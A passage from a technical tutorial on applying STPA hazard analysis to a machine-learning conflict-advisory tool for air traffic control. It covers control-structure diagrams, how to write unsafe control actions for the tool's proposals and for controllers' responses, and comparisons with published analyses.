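So far the diagram shows the tool's outputs but not the commands people give it. In the running example, suppose the air traffic controller can dismiss a proposal or exclude a flight. These commands need downward arrows, so the analyst moves the tool's box slightly below the air traffic controller's and keeps the note on the proposal arrow.

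A clearance entered into the system is other information, because it gives the tool the air traffic controller's decision about an aircraft without commanding the tool to do anything. If the design provides no way to enter spoken clearances, the analyst should leave the arrow out and record the gap. Drawing an arrow for an input the designers should have provided would hide the cause of the stale proposal.

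People who can command the tool also need feedback about its condition. An air traffic controller who is supposed to stop relying on a faulty conflict tool needs to know whether it is running, whether it is receiving all the radar tracks, and which flights somebody has excluded. Without this feedback, the controller cannot tell a frozen panel from a sector with no conflicts.

The person who can switch the tool off may not be the air traffic controller who uses it. If one tool serves several sectors, a supervisor might switch it off because of a fault in one of them while air traffic controllers in the others are still relying on it. The diagram therefore needs a separate arrow from the supervisor to the tool for the power switch, and another from the supervisor to everyone who has to know that the tool is off.

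### The people who train, configure and update the model

A first drawing can show the developer as a single box, but the finished diagram needs more detail for both the developer and the tool. According to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, none of the studies it surveyed drew control structures with anything smaller than a whole component. If the tool is a closed box, the analyst can show that people change it but not which part they change. Drawing the process model and control algorithm inside the box solves this. The training data arrow can then lead to the patterns the tool has learned, and the display settings arrow to the rules that decide when a proposal appears.

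Fleming and colleagues draw development and operations as two linked control structures because they have different safety responsibilities. This suits a machine-learning tool well. In development, the controllers are the people who select training data, set the training objective and approve new versions of the model. In operations, they are the air traffic controller, the supervisor and the engineers who install and configure the tool. Models pass from development to operations, and problem reports should go back to development.

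*From Silos to Systems* gives a reason to divide the development side further. It draws separate controllers for the teams that collect and process data, and reports that model developers often use data that another group collected earlier, with no feedback between the two. For the conflict tool, the people who keep the archive of past clearances might know that telephone calls explain some of them, but the developer has never asked. If the diagram includes an arrow between the two groups, or a note that it is missing, the analyst can investigate that link.

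Configuration can cause the late proposal without any fault in the model. Suppose air traffic controllers complain about false alarms, and an engineer sets the panel to show only conflicts less than 120 seconds away. The model still predicts conflicts eight minutes ahead, but every proposal now appears at least 20 seconds too late for a descent of one level. The label on the engineer's arrow should therefore include the setting, "minimum and maximum warning time", because a label such as "maintenance" would not reveal this problem.

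Updates to the model are also control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* analyses an application that recommends hiking trails, and its diagram includes an arrow for data scientists changing the language model's version or instructions. The UCAs for this arrow include upgrading too early without a thorough analysis and upgrading too late. In one loss scenario, the data scientists trust the improvements in a new version and do not check how it works with the rest of the system. A conflict tool could have the same problem if a new model predicts conflicts more accurately but takes longer to produce each proposal.

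The diagram should also show whether anyone can stop an update. If the developer can replace the model remotely, the arrow runs straight from the developer to the tool. If the service provider's engineers have to test and install each version, the arrow passes through them, and they become controllers with a decision to make. Suppose the running example works in this second way. The finished diagram then has these arrows around the tool, in addition to the ordinary loop of clearances and feedback between the air traffic controller and the aircraft:

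| From | To | What the arrow carries | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and flight-plan systems | Tool | Tracks and flight plans | Other information |
| Tool | Air traffic controller | Predicted conflict: aircraft pair and time remaining | Other information |
| Tool | Air traffic controller | Proposed clearance: aircraft and level | Control action without authority |
| Tool | Air traffic controller, supervisor and engineers | Faults, missing tracks, excluded flights and model version | Feedback |
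| Air traffic controller | Tool | Dismiss proposal, exclude or restore flight | Control action |
| Supervisor | Tool | Switch on or off | Control action |
| Supervisor | Air traffic controller | Notice that the tool is on or off | Other information |
| Engineers | Tool | Warning times, installation of a model version | Control action |
| Developer | Model in training | Training data and objective | Control action |
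| Model in training | Developer | Test results | Feedback |
| Developer | Engineers | New model version, test results and known limits | Other information |
| Engineers | Developer | Faults, rejected proposals and incident reports | Feedback |

The table has no arrow for spoken clearances because this design has no way to enter them. It also has no arrow from the air traffic controller to the engineers. The engineers are supposed to pass rejected proposals to the developer, but an air traffic controller can reject a proposal by ignoring it, which leaves no record of the reason. Leveson and Thomas note that a control path typically has a parallel feedback path. Here the developer's feedback path is missing its first link, so the developer could keep releasing new versions without learning why air traffic controllers ignored the old one.

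## Writing unsafe control actions for the tool's advice

Once "A descend to FL340" is on the list of control actions, the analyst can work out when it would be dangerous for the tool to show it or not to show it. Each such case is a UCA. The procedure is the same as for a clearance, but the wording needs more care because a proposal has no effect on an aircraft until a person acts on it.

### The five parts of a UCA

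Leveson and Thomas build every UCA from five parts: a source, a type, a control action, a context and a link to one or more hazards. In one of their examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes engage during a normal takeoff. The same form fits the conflict tool:

| Part | Automatic brakes | Conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Autobrake | Conflict tool |
| Type | Provides | Provides |
| Control action | Brake command | Proposed clearance, "A descend to FL340" |
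| Context | During a normal takeoff | While C is at FL340, 25 nautical miles ahead and flying towards A |
| Link to hazard | The aircraft slows down after the speed at which the crew must commit to taking off | H-1: aircraft violate minimum separation |

A and C approach each other at a quarter of a nautical mile per second. Eighty seconds after the proposal appears, A leaves FL350, just as C comes within 5 nautical miles. If A had stayed at FL350, C would have passed safely 1,000 feet below.

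Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include anything relevant, such as the state of the aircraft, the weather, earlier actions or a value in the command itself.

They also warn against two mistakes that are easy to make with advice. One is to write the outcome instead of the context, as in "the tool proposes FL340, resulting in a loss of separation". That sentence can't become a useful requirement because it leaves out the circumstances in which the tool should not propose FL340. The other is to write a belief, as in "the tool proposes FL340 when it wrongly calculates that the level is free". The context should describe the actual traffic, and the wrong calculation belongs with the causes. This matters with a learned tool because its developer may argue that the proposal was right given the data. If C is at FL340, the proposal is unsafe whether or not the tool had C's position.

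The link from a UCA to its hazard should include a comment as well as the hazard number. Leveson and Thomas recommend a comment wherever the connection isn't obvious, and *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* includes a rationale for every UCA. For advice, the comment should explain what the air traffic controller does between the message and the hazard.

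Some analysts skip the hazard and link UCAs directly to losses. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, did so partly because experts who didn't know STPA found the consequences easier to grasp. This works less well for advice, because a bad proposal is already several steps from a loss of separation and even further from a collision. A sceptical reader could more easily dismiss the entry as far-fetched.

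### What "leads to a hazard" means when a person decides

Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment, so it doesn't have to cause a hazard every time. For example, if an aircraft's brakes engage early in the takeoff, the crew may switch them off and nothing happens. In the worst case, the brakes engage just after the crew has committed to taking off, with a strong tailwind, and the aircraft runs off the runway. Braking during takeoff stays on the list of UCAs because this worst case is possible.

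To apply this to advice, the analyst must decide how badly the air traffic controller might respond. If the worst case included every possible human error, even a perfect proposal would be unsafe, since someone could read "descend" and say "climb". A workable limit is to assume that the air traffic controller acts on a proposal as shown, and that nobody notices a conflict the tool fails to show. Misreading a good proposal then belongs in the loss scenarios. This limit is similar to the one in the braking example, where the worst case includes a crew that can't recover in time but not one that deliberately makes matters worse.

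Safeguards don't change this. Leveson and Thomas point out that nobody would deliberately design automatic brakes to misbehave just because the aircraft has a second braking system. Likewise, no developer would have the conflict tool propose occupied levels because the air traffic controller will probably notice.

However, an air traffic controller isn't quite a safeguard in this sense. A second braking system acts after the first has gone wrong, whereas the tool's proposal has no effect until the controller acts on it. One could therefore argue that the only UCA is the bad clearance, and that the proposal is just one of its causes.

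In STPA, the analyst can list UCAs for both the tool's proposal and the clearance, and trace one to the other. Leveson and Thomas include an unsafe input from another controller among the reasons a controller might issue a UCA, and they expect the analyst to have already found that input when examining the other controller's UCAs. One controller's UCA can thus prompt another's.

### The complaint that every bad suggestion becomes unsafe

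These rules produce a long list. A developer may well complain that if air traffic controllers reject nine out of ten unsafe proposals, calling all ten "unsafe" exaggerates the risk and makes the serious cases harder to find among the trivial ones.

Many bad suggestions are not UCAs, though. A turn that keeps A clear of other aircraft but adds four minutes to its flight is poor advice. It doesn't lead to H-1, however, so it isn't a UCA unless the analyst has also defined delay as a hazard. Fleming and colleagues likewise left a "not provided" cell empty in their table for the In-Trail Procedure, because no loss of separation follows if a crew doesn't start the climb or descent.

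The word "unsafe" marks behaviour that the designers should prevent or make harmless, whether or not harm is likely. The analyst can decide later how much effort each entry deserves, though STPA gives little help with this. Harkleroad and colleagues found that it provides no direct way to prioritise requirements, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) treats ranking UCAs as a separate task. Ranking the entries is better than deleting them, because the estimate that people will catch nine out of ten errors may come from a quiet week, and a deleted entry won't be there to revisit when traffic grows.

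The complaint is partly valid for a learned tool. Engineers can write a rule that never proposes an occupied level, but a model trained on data will probably propose one occasionally unless something else checks its output. The UCA is still correct, but meeting the resulting requirement may take more than better training.

### The four types applied to the running example

Here is one UCA of each kind for the conflict tool, with timing and duration each split into two kinds. All of them link to H-1.

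| Label | Type | Unsafe control action | What the air traffic controller then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | Not provided | The tool proposes nothing while A and B are heading for a loss of separation and neither has a clearance that prevents it | Leaves both aircraft at FL350 |
| T-2 | Provided | The tool proposes FL340 for A while C is at that level, 25 nautical miles ahead and flying towards A | Clears A into C's path |
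| T-3 | Too late | The tool first shows "A descend to FL340" less than 140 seconds before A and B lose separation | Gives the clearance, but A can't complete the descent in time |
| T-4 | Too early | The tool proposes the descent 20 minutes ahead, while the forecast is still too uncertain | Sends A down for a conflict that may never happen, into traffic that the tool hasn't yet taken into account |
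| T-5 | Stopped too soon | The tool withdraws the proposal while A and B are still heading for a loss of separation | Assumes that the conflict has gone and turns to other traffic |
| T-6 | Applied too long | The tool still shows "A descend to FL340" after C has clearance to that level | Reads out the stale proposal |

The 140 seconds in T-3 come from the time budget for this manoeuvre, so a different manoeuvre needs its own figure. A descent of 2,000 feet at the same rate would take a minute longer and raise the limit to 200 seconds. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD seconds" in their braking examples when nobody has settled the number. That is better than "too late" alone, because it shows that someone still has to find the figure.

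T-4 covers advice that comes too early, which can be unsafe because forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. At 480 seconds, an error of about 50 knots in B's speed would make the prediction false, while at 20 minutes an error of about 20 knots would be enough. Descending early also exposes A to more oncoming traffic. FL340 is normally a westbound level and A is flying east, so oncoming aircraft approach it at 15 nautical miles a minute. If A descends 12 minutes sooner than it needs to, it meets another 180 nautical miles' worth of oncoming traffic.

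T-3 and T-4 define the window in which the proposal is useful. The lower end, 140 seconds, is set by the time people and aircraft need to respond, and the upper end by how far ahead the forecast is reliable. If tests showed that the forecast was reliable only in the last 120 seconds, there would be no window, and the tool would be unsuitable for proposing this descent.

Timing also includes order. Suppose the tool can propose two clearances, one moving C down to FL320 and one sending A to the level C has left. Showing the proposal for A first would be a UCA, even though both clearances are sound.

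Some cases fit more than one type. In T-2, A could safely start descending about 40 seconds later, once C had passed and was 5 nautical miles behind, so an analyst could just as well classify the proposal as too early. The choice doesn't matter as long as the table includes the case and states its context precisely.

### When an advisory counts as continuous

T-5 and T-6 apply only if the advisory is continuous, like an assigned heading and unlike a level clearance. A proposal that stays on the panel is continuous, because the tool is in effect recommending the descent for as long as the text is visible. A spoken message or a single chime is discrete. The analyst can check whether someone who looks up a minute later would still receive the advice. If so, the tool can still be giving the advice after conditions have changed and it is no longer safe.

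Published analyses differ on whether advice has a duration. Leveson's TCAS analysis treated an advisory as having one. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) treats "inform human driver" as a control action of the automated driving system. Its UCAs include giving the driver too much information, no information, and information at the wrong time, but it marks duration as not applicable. That is reasonable for a brief announcement, but if the same information stayed on a dashboard screen, the analyst would need to fill in the duration column.

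The alternative is to model "show proposal" and "withdraw proposal" as two discrete commands. T-5 then becomes withdrawing too early, and T-6 becomes withdrawing too late or not at all. Listing "withdraw proposal" as a command makes developers decide what triggers it, which they may never specify if they think of the tool only as something that shows advice.

### Silence

T-1 covers a tool that shows no advice when it should show some. How to write the entry depends on what the panel shows when the tool has nothing to propose. If the panel is blank, a missed conflict is a case of advice not provided. If it displays "No conflicts", that message can be false, and the analyst should add a second entry for providing it while A and B are heading for a loss of separation. The two entries may need different remedies, because the developer could remove the message without making the tool any better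 at finding conflicts.

A tool may also give no advice because it has found a conflict but no safe way to resolve it. Suppose it can propose only changes of one level, and other aircraft occupy both FL340 and FL360. Proposing either level leads to the hazard, and so does proposing nothing. The analyst can't fix this by rewording the UCA. The design needs another output, such as "Conflict between A and B, no level available", so that the air traffic controller knows to look for a turn instead.

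### Correct but needless advice

An alert can follow the tool's rules exactly and still be useless to the person who receives it. For example, Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, studied TCAS advisories between aircraft with 500 or 1,000 feet of vertical separation. They report that some aviation organisations wanted fewer advisories, especially those perceived as unnecessary.

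A needless proposal is a UCA only if accepting it could lead to a hazard. Fleming and colleagues included a crew abandoning the In-Trail Procedure unnecessarily, because doing so might violate the separation minimum. Likewise, if B will pass 7 nautical miles from A, the tool's proposal that A descend is unsafe if C is near FL340. If FL340 is empty for the whole time that A would spend there, the descent only wastes fuel.

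Needless advice can also do harm by taking up the controller's attention. If the tool displays an unnecessary proposal over an urgent one when A and B are 150 seconds from losing separation, a delay of more than 10 seconds makes the descent too late. This case deserves an entry because its context contains everything needed to explain the hazard.

People also learn to ignore the panel after weeks of needless alerts. It is clearer to record this habit as a cause of the air traffic controller's failure to respond to a real conflict than as an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include earlier actions, so an analyst could write "after many unnecessary alerts". But no single alert in the series would be the unsafe one, and the analyst would have to set an arbitrary number for "many".

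If an analyst feels sure that a UCA matters but can't link it to a hazard, Leveson and Thomas suggest that a hazard may be missing. But adding "the air traffic controller is overloaded" would link almost every message to a hazard, since each takes some attention. The table would then no longer separate dangerous advice from merely annoying advice.

### Wrong confidence and wrong ranking

A proposal may be the right kind of action but have the wrong parameter value. Leveson and Thomas include this problem in the second type of unsafe control action. Whenever a command has a parameter, the analyst should consider whether its value could be insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction. Their examples are braking too weakly and braking on one side only. One parameter of the conflict tool's proposals is the level. Sending aircraft A down 500 feet would be insufficient, and sending it up instead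 of down could be the wrong direction.

By the goal test, a confidence percentage is information, but it also affects whether controllers accept the proposal beside it, so it makes sense to treat it as another of the proposal's parameters. Suppose the panel shows 95% confidence that the descent will keep A clear of all traffic. If such proposals turn out to be safe only 80% of the time in busy sectors, the figure is excessive. Out of 100 proposals, 20 would be unsafe instead of the expected 5, and controllers would check them less carefully than they should. If the figure is insufficient, such as 50% beside a good proposal, a controller may spend a minute looking for something better, which is dangerous if only 150 seconds remain.

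The context of such a UCA has to cover a class of situations, because a single miss doesn't make a forecast with 95% confidence wrong. Such forecasts should miss one time in twenty. An entry could read "The tool shows 95% confidence in traffic where fewer than 95% of such proposals are safe". The analyst has to name the class, for example by traffic density, look-ahead time or type of manoeuvre, because a tool that is well calibrated over a whole year can still be badly overconfident during thunderstorms.

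Rank works much the same way. If the tool lists three manoeuvres and puts an unsafe one first, that manoeuvre's rank is excessive. If it puts the only safe manoeuvre fourth on a panel that shows only three, the rank is insufficient, and the effect is the same as not proposing it. Listing an unsafe option lower down is still a UCA of the "provided" type, because the air traffic controller may have good reasons to reject the options above it.

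### Whether reliance belongs in the context

Writing T-1 as "the tool proposes nothing while the air traffic controller is relying on it to find conflicts" weakens the entry. When the analyst inverts this UCA, the developer has to make the tool show conflicts only when people rely on it, and a manual that tells them not to rely on it would seem to meet that requirement. The reliance condition makes the link to the hazard easier to believe, but it is unnecessary because the worst-case rule already assumes that nobody else finds the conflict.

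The context "while the air traffic controller trusts the tool too much" is also faulty because trust is a belief. Trust may explain why a person accepts a bad proposal, but the context should contain only actual conditions.

Some forms of reliance are actual conditions, though, and an analyst can check them. A unit may have stopped requiring a manual scan for conflicts, or it may allow 16 aircraft in a sector when the tool is running and 12 when it isn't. An entry such as "The tool stops proposing manoeuvres while the sector holds more than 12 aircraft" is worth listing with T-1, because it requires the unit to have a way to reduce traffic when the tool stops, as well as a tool that rarely stops.

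*From Silos to Systems* supports paying attention to such working arrangements. It found that the four types applied to AI systems with little modification, but that an analyst often had to consider the social as well as the technical setting to decide which type fit. The most common UCAs came from a malfunctioning controller, such as an early-warning system whose wrong alarm influences a physician. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse, and some arose without any technical failure because the teams involved had incompatible processes.

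### Whether four types are enough

Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning that they can be divided into subcategories but there is no fifth type. A controller either issues a control action or doesn't. If it does, the action may be wrong for the situation, start at the wrong time or, if it lasts, end at the wrong time. The same reasoning applies to advice, because a tool either shows something or doesn't.

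Other researchers have nevertheless used longer lists. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung examined automatic advice for an unmanned aircraft that must stay at least 500 feet horizontally from other aircraft. They combined STPA's control loop with HAZOP (Hazard and Operability study), in which a team of experts applies guide words such as "no" or "late" to a system's intended behaviour to find ways the system could depart from it. In their worked example, applying "no" to the command for an avoidance manoeuvre gives a scenario in which the aircraft fails to detect the other one and flies on.

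Their guide words translate into STPA's types as follows:

| Guide word | Type of UCA | Example for the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not provided | No proposal for A and B |
| Wrong | Provided | FL340 proposed while C is there |
| Early, late | Too early, too late | Proposal shown 20 minutes or 120 seconds ahead |
| Less, more | Provided, with an insufficient or excessive parameter | Confidence too low or too high |
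| Conflicting | Provided, with another controller's message in the context | FL340 proposed for A while a fuel-saving tool proposes it for C |

Every guide word fits within the four types, so the list doesn't refute the claim of completeness. But the guide words don't cover all four types. None refers directly to duration, and the parameters Downes and Chung list, such as direction, distance and speed, don't include it either. An analyst who used only their words could easily miss the stale proposal in T-6.

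Even so, "conflicting" is a useful addition because it gives someone who goes through one tool's messages row by row a reason to think about a second tool. Downes and Chung also name "part of", a guide word they didn't use, which would suit advice well. If the tool works out "A descend to FL340 after passing C" and the panel cuts off the last three words, the air traffic controller receives a proposal that is dangerous because the condition is missing.

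Their paper can't show how much the extra words help, because they did not compare them with STPA's four types. They also planned to ask specialists whether they would reach the same conclusions as the models, but had not yet done so. The advice in their paper supports an autonomous vehicle, which leaves out the air traffic controller, the person who matters most here. HAZOP is also limited because it looks for departures from what the designers intended. If an engineer sets the panel to show only conflicts less than 120 seconds away, late proposals are what the engineer intended, so HAZOP can miss them. STPA catches them because it checks whether an action leads to a hazard.

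STPA's own list has grown in the same way. Leveson's 2004 tables for TCAS had an entry for removing an advisory too soon but none for leaving it too long, and the method's developers added "applied too long" only in 2011. The addition wasn't logically necessary, because with enough detail in the context, "provided" and "not provided" would cover every case. T-6, for example, is also a case of providing a proposal while C has clearance to FL340. The finer types remind the analyst of cases to consider, and extra guide words can do the same without becoming new categories. Work on AI, including *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), has mostly kept the standard list.

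Completeness also applies only to the types. The analyst may still overlook some contexts, and most omissions are likely to occur there. Harkleroad and colleagues concluded that STPA, like any other method, can't by itself ensure that an analysis captures every safety issue, because the result depends on the available information, expertise and resources. *FASR* presents software that aims to identify UCAs automatically and completely, with an aircraft's braking unit as the test case. The software relies on formal methods, so its results can be complete only for the behaviour that somebody has modeled. Modeling a braking unit is far easier than modeling a learned tool and the traffic around it.

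Without such software, an analyst can still search for contexts systematically by combining the relevant conditions. For "A descend to FL340", A and B may be in conflict with at least 140 seconds left, in conflict with less, or not in conflict. FL340 may be free, occupied by an aircraft in A's path, or empty but promised to another aircraft. That gives nine combinations. Showing this proposal would be unsafe in seven, unnecessary in one, and right only when there is a conflict, enough time and a free level. Adding a third condition, such as whether the air traffic controller has already turned B, doubles the number to 18. The grid soon becomes too large to fill in by hand, but a small one is a good check on a table written from memory.

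## Writing unsafe control actions for the person who decides

The four types of UCA also apply to the air traffic controller, who controls both the traffic and, to some extent, the tool. The controller directs traffic with clearances such as "A descend to FL340", and can accept, edit, dismiss or ignore the tool's proposal, or switch the tool off. Clearances and responses to the tool need separate tables because the safety of a clearance depends on where the aircraft are, while the safety of a dismissal depends on what the tool does afterwards.

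### When a response to the tool is a control action

In the running example, an air traffic controller who accepts or edits a proposal sends nothing to the tool. One who agrees with "A descend to FL340" speaks the clearance, and one who prefers FL330 says "FL330" instead. Both are clearances and belong in the clearance table. With a click-to-send tool, the click issues the clearance, so the click belongs there too.

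Pressing an accept button that only informs the tool is a control action because it changes what the tool does next. Suppose the tool stops showing the conflict between A and B when someone presses the button. An air traffic controller could press it, answer a call from another aircraft and forget to speak the clearance. The panel would then show no conflict while both aircraft were still at FL350.

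Dismissing a proposal may only remove the text from the screen, or it may also suppress alerts for the same two aircraft for the next several minutes. The analyst has to ask the developer which happens, because the button looks the same either way.

Ignoring a proposal is not a control action, since the person sends nothing. It appears in the tables as a clearance not given or a proposal not dismissed. But the software may treat the lack of a response as input, for example by recording every unused proposal as a rejection.

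Such records matter if the developer trains the next model on them. If air traffic controllers dismiss sound proposals during busy periods just to clear the panel, a model trained on these dismissals could learn to propose fewer descents in heavy traffic, although nobody intended this. The dismissal is a control action on the panel but only feedback to the developer, because control involves purposeful decisions and the developer decides what to do with the feedback. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, often using data collected over days or weeks.

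If the software retrains itself on dismissals that no one reviews, no developer decides what the model learns from them, so the analyst should also list the dismissal as a control action on the model.

The following UCAs cover the commands people can give the tool in the running example. All of them link to H-1, the violation of minimum separation.

| Label | Control action | Type | Unsafe control action | How it can lead to the hazard |
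|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Dismiss proposal | Provided | The air traffic controller dismisses the proposal for A while A and B are heading for a loss of separation and neither has a clearance that prevents it | The tool suppresses later alerts for the pair, and nobody returns to the conflict |
| R-2 | Dismiss proposal | Not provided | The air traffic controller does not dismiss "A descend to FL340" after clearing C to that level | A colleague takes over the sector and reads out the proposal |
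| R-3 | Restore flight | Not provided | The air traffic controller does not restore B to the tool's calculations while A and B are heading for a loss of separation | The tool proposes nothing |
| R-4 | Switch off | Provided | The supervisor switches the tool off while the sector holds more aircraft than the unit allows without it | The air traffic controller misses a conflict in the heavy traffic |
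| R-5 | Switch off | Not provided | The supervisor leaves the tool on while it is not receiving the tracks of aircraft at FL340 | The tool proposes an occupied level, and the air traffic controller clears A to it |

The entries for the supervisor follow an example by Leveson and Thomas, in which a flight crew can power off the automatic brake unit. It is unsafe to leave the unit on when the brakes behave abnormally, or to power it off when it is working and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function. Leveson and Thomas mark duration as not applicable, because leaving the unit off too long counts as a missing or late "power on" command. R-3 treats an excluded flight in the same way.

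R-2 relies on a person to clear a stale proposal instead of requiring the tool to withdraw it. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. They analysed how people would use a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays and found that many hazards came from premature actions, mismatched timing and misread system states. They wrote requirements that constrain the robot, so that safety depends less on people's timing.

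### The clearance table with and without the tool

The table for "A descend to FL340" would look like this before the unit had a tool:

| Type | Unsafe control action by the air traffic controller | What changes when the tool arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not clear A to FL340 while A and B are heading for a loss of separation and no other clearance prevents it | Nothing. The tool may have missed the conflict, but that is a cause |
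| Provided | Clears A to FL340 while C is in A's path and is at that level or has clearance to it | Nothing. A bad proposal is one more possible cause |
| Too late | Starts giving the clearance less than 95 seconds before A and B lose separation | Nothing. The 140-second limit applies to the tool's proposal |
| Out of order | Clears A to FL340 first and only then moves C out of that level | Nothing. The tool may have listed the two clearances in the wrong order |
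| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because the clearance is a single message | Nothing. The proposal may stay on the panel, but the clearance is still a single message |

The first entry includes "no other clearance prevents it" because a descent is only one way to separate A and B. Without those words, an air traffic controller who safely turned B would have committed a UCA.

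Introducing the tool may still lead an analyst to correct an old omission, such as a context that covers aircraft already at FL340 but not those cleared to that level.

### Facts in the context, beliefs in the causes

The table stays the same because the context of a UCA states facts, whether the UCA is for a person or the tool, and beliefs belong with the causes. For example, "Clears A to FL340 while C is at that level" is a UCA, and "thinks that the tool has checked the level" is a possible cause.

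Inverting a badly written UCA produces a bad constraint. "Must not clear A to FL340 when wrongly believing that the level is free" is impossible to follow, since people who hold a false belief don't know that it is false. "Must not clear A to FL340 because the tool proposes it" would forbid following good advice as well as bad. A well-written UCA produces a constraint that a person or a program can check, such as "Must not clear A to FL340 while C is in A's path and is at that level or has clearance to it."

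Published analyses sometimes break the rule. Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, and one of their UCAs includes a person's belief that the agent is safe.

Some contexts mention the tool without describing a belief, as in "clears A to FL340 while C is at that level and the panel is proposing it". The part about the panel is true, but the clearance would be just as unsafe if the panel were blank. The analyst can test each condition by deleting it and checking whether the action is still unsafe. If it is, the condition isn't needed. By the same test, C's clearance stays in R-2, because without it there may be no reason to dismiss the proposal.

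The tool's influence on clearances therefore appears only among the causes, unless its advice has its own UCA table. Someone who compared the clearance tables from before and after the tool's introduction would find no difference and might conclude that the tool adds no risk. But the unchanged table also makes clear that software help does not weaken the air traffic controller's duty to keep A away from C, and the unit can keep using the table if it switches to another tool.

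### Sound and unsound advice, followed or not followed

Once the advice and the clearance each have a table, the analyst can check how they combine. Advice is sound if acting on it would keep the aircraft separated. The analyst has to judge this by the traffic at the time of the manoeuvre.

| Advice | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: FL340 is free | A descends and avoids B, if the clearance comes in time | Safe if another clearance separates A and B in time, such as a turn for B |
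| Unsound: C is in A's path at FL340 | A descends into C's path | A avoids C but still needs another clearance to avoid B |

Following unsound advice is the only combination that leads directly to the hazard, but each of the other three can also be unsafe. Rejecting unsound advice is the easiest to misjudge, because a test that counted every such rejection as a success would miss the cases in which nobody then dealt with B.

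"Does not follow sound advice" is therefore a poor UCA, because it would include an air traffic controller who chose a different turn that was also good. The clearance table already covers the dangerous case, in which no clearance separates A and B. The reasons people accept or reject too much advice belong in the loss scenarios.

### When rejecting bad advice takes too long

In the running example, an air traffic controller can use up the 340 spare seconds while handling a bad proposal correctly.

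Suppose C is at FL340, 100 nautical miles ahead of A and flying towards it. If A descended, it would meet C at that level 80 seconds before A and B were due to lose separation.

| Time left | What happens |
|---|---|
| 480 s | The tool proposes "A descend to FL340" |
| 435 s | The air traffic controller notices C and telephones the next sector to ask whether C will change level |
| 285 s | The answer is no. The air traffic controller rejects the proposal and turns to other aircraft that have been calling |
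| 185 s | The air traffic controller starts looking for another manoeuvre |
| 75 s | The air traffic controller starts clearing A to climb to FL360, which is free |
| 40 s | A starts to climb |
| 0 s | A has climbed about 670 feet, and the horizontal distance to B falls below 5 nautical miles |

The air traffic controller was right to reject the descent and choose the climb, but started giving the clearance 20 seconds too late. In the clearance table for the climb, this is a UCA of the "too late" type. One of its causes is the tool's own UCA of proposing an occupied level. The comment on that UCA should therefore explain that it can lead to the hazard either if the controller follows the proposal or if the controller spends too long rejecting it.

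The example doesn't prove that the unit would be safer without the tool, because the proposal also alerted the controller to the conflict eight minutes ahead. Without the tool, the controller might have noticed A and B later, but would have started by looking for a free level.

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) describes similar ways an operator can run out of time. The operator approves or denies plans that automation draws up for several drones. In one scenario, a plan becomes urgent while it waits for review, and the system does not warn the operator. In another, the software revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it.

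Both could happen with the conflict tool. A proposal can look the same on the panel with 150 seconds left as with 480. An air traffic controller who did nothing else would have 385 seconds to assess proposals before the last moment to start speaking, enough for eight 45-second assessments. If the tool replaced each rejected proposal with another bad one, assessing them could use up all of that time. If it changed the proposal every 40 seconds, the controller would never finish assessing one.

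### Whether failing to override is an action not provided

When a person follows a wrong recommendation, the analyst can describe the error as something the person did or failed to do. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses both descriptions in its study of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules instead of a learned model, but like the conflict tool, it leaves the decision to a person.

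When explaining their method, de Troya and colleagues classify a failure to overturn a wrong recommendation as an "action not provided when needed". In their results, however, they write the UCA as "Caseworker approves erroneous Avola recommendation", which is an action provided. The caseworker makes the same mistake in both versions, but the UCA type changes because the control action is overturning in the first and approving in the second.

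Other analyses use one version or the other. Johnson and colleagues treat approval as the control action. Their operator can approve a plan that doesn't meet the mission's objectives, fail to approve one that does, or approve a plan too late. Barrett and colleagues classify a person's failure to take an inadequate AI agent out of operation as "not provided", and taking it out too late as a timing error.

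Both choices fit the systems concerned. The drones' automation waits for approval before it carries out a plan, so the danger is that someone approves a bad one. The AI agent keeps working until somebody stops it, so the danger is that nobody does. An analyst can choose between them by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the recommendation takes effect anyway, failing to override it is an action not provided, but if it has no effect until the person acts, following it is an action provided.

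In the running example, A stays at FL350 if nobody responds to the proposal. An air traffic controller who reads out a bad proposal has therefore provided an unsafe clearance. Writing "does not override the proposal" would imply an override command, which the control structure does not contain. It would also suggest that the air traffic controller must answer every proposal, which the design does not require.

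By this test, approval is also the better choice for Avola, because the caseworker makes the final decision. But "erroneous recommendation" is still a weak context because, although it is a fact, it doesn't identify the error. The resulting requirement therefore doesn't specify what the caseworker should check. A stronger UCA would be "The caseworker does not grant benefits to an applicant who meets the legal conditions". In this "not provided" UCA, the missing action is now the grant, and the context describes the applicant instead of the tool.

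Treating the override as the missing action has some merit. The municipality's public register of algorithms presents the caseworker as the final decision-maker, and describing the unsafe action as a missing override draws attention to the failure of that safeguard. Working arrangements can also make acceptance the default. According to de Troya and colleagues, caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendation. If a caseworker can agree with one click but must write a report to disagree, an analyst has good reason to list "override" as a control action and examine what prevents it.

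### Unsafe combinations of control actions

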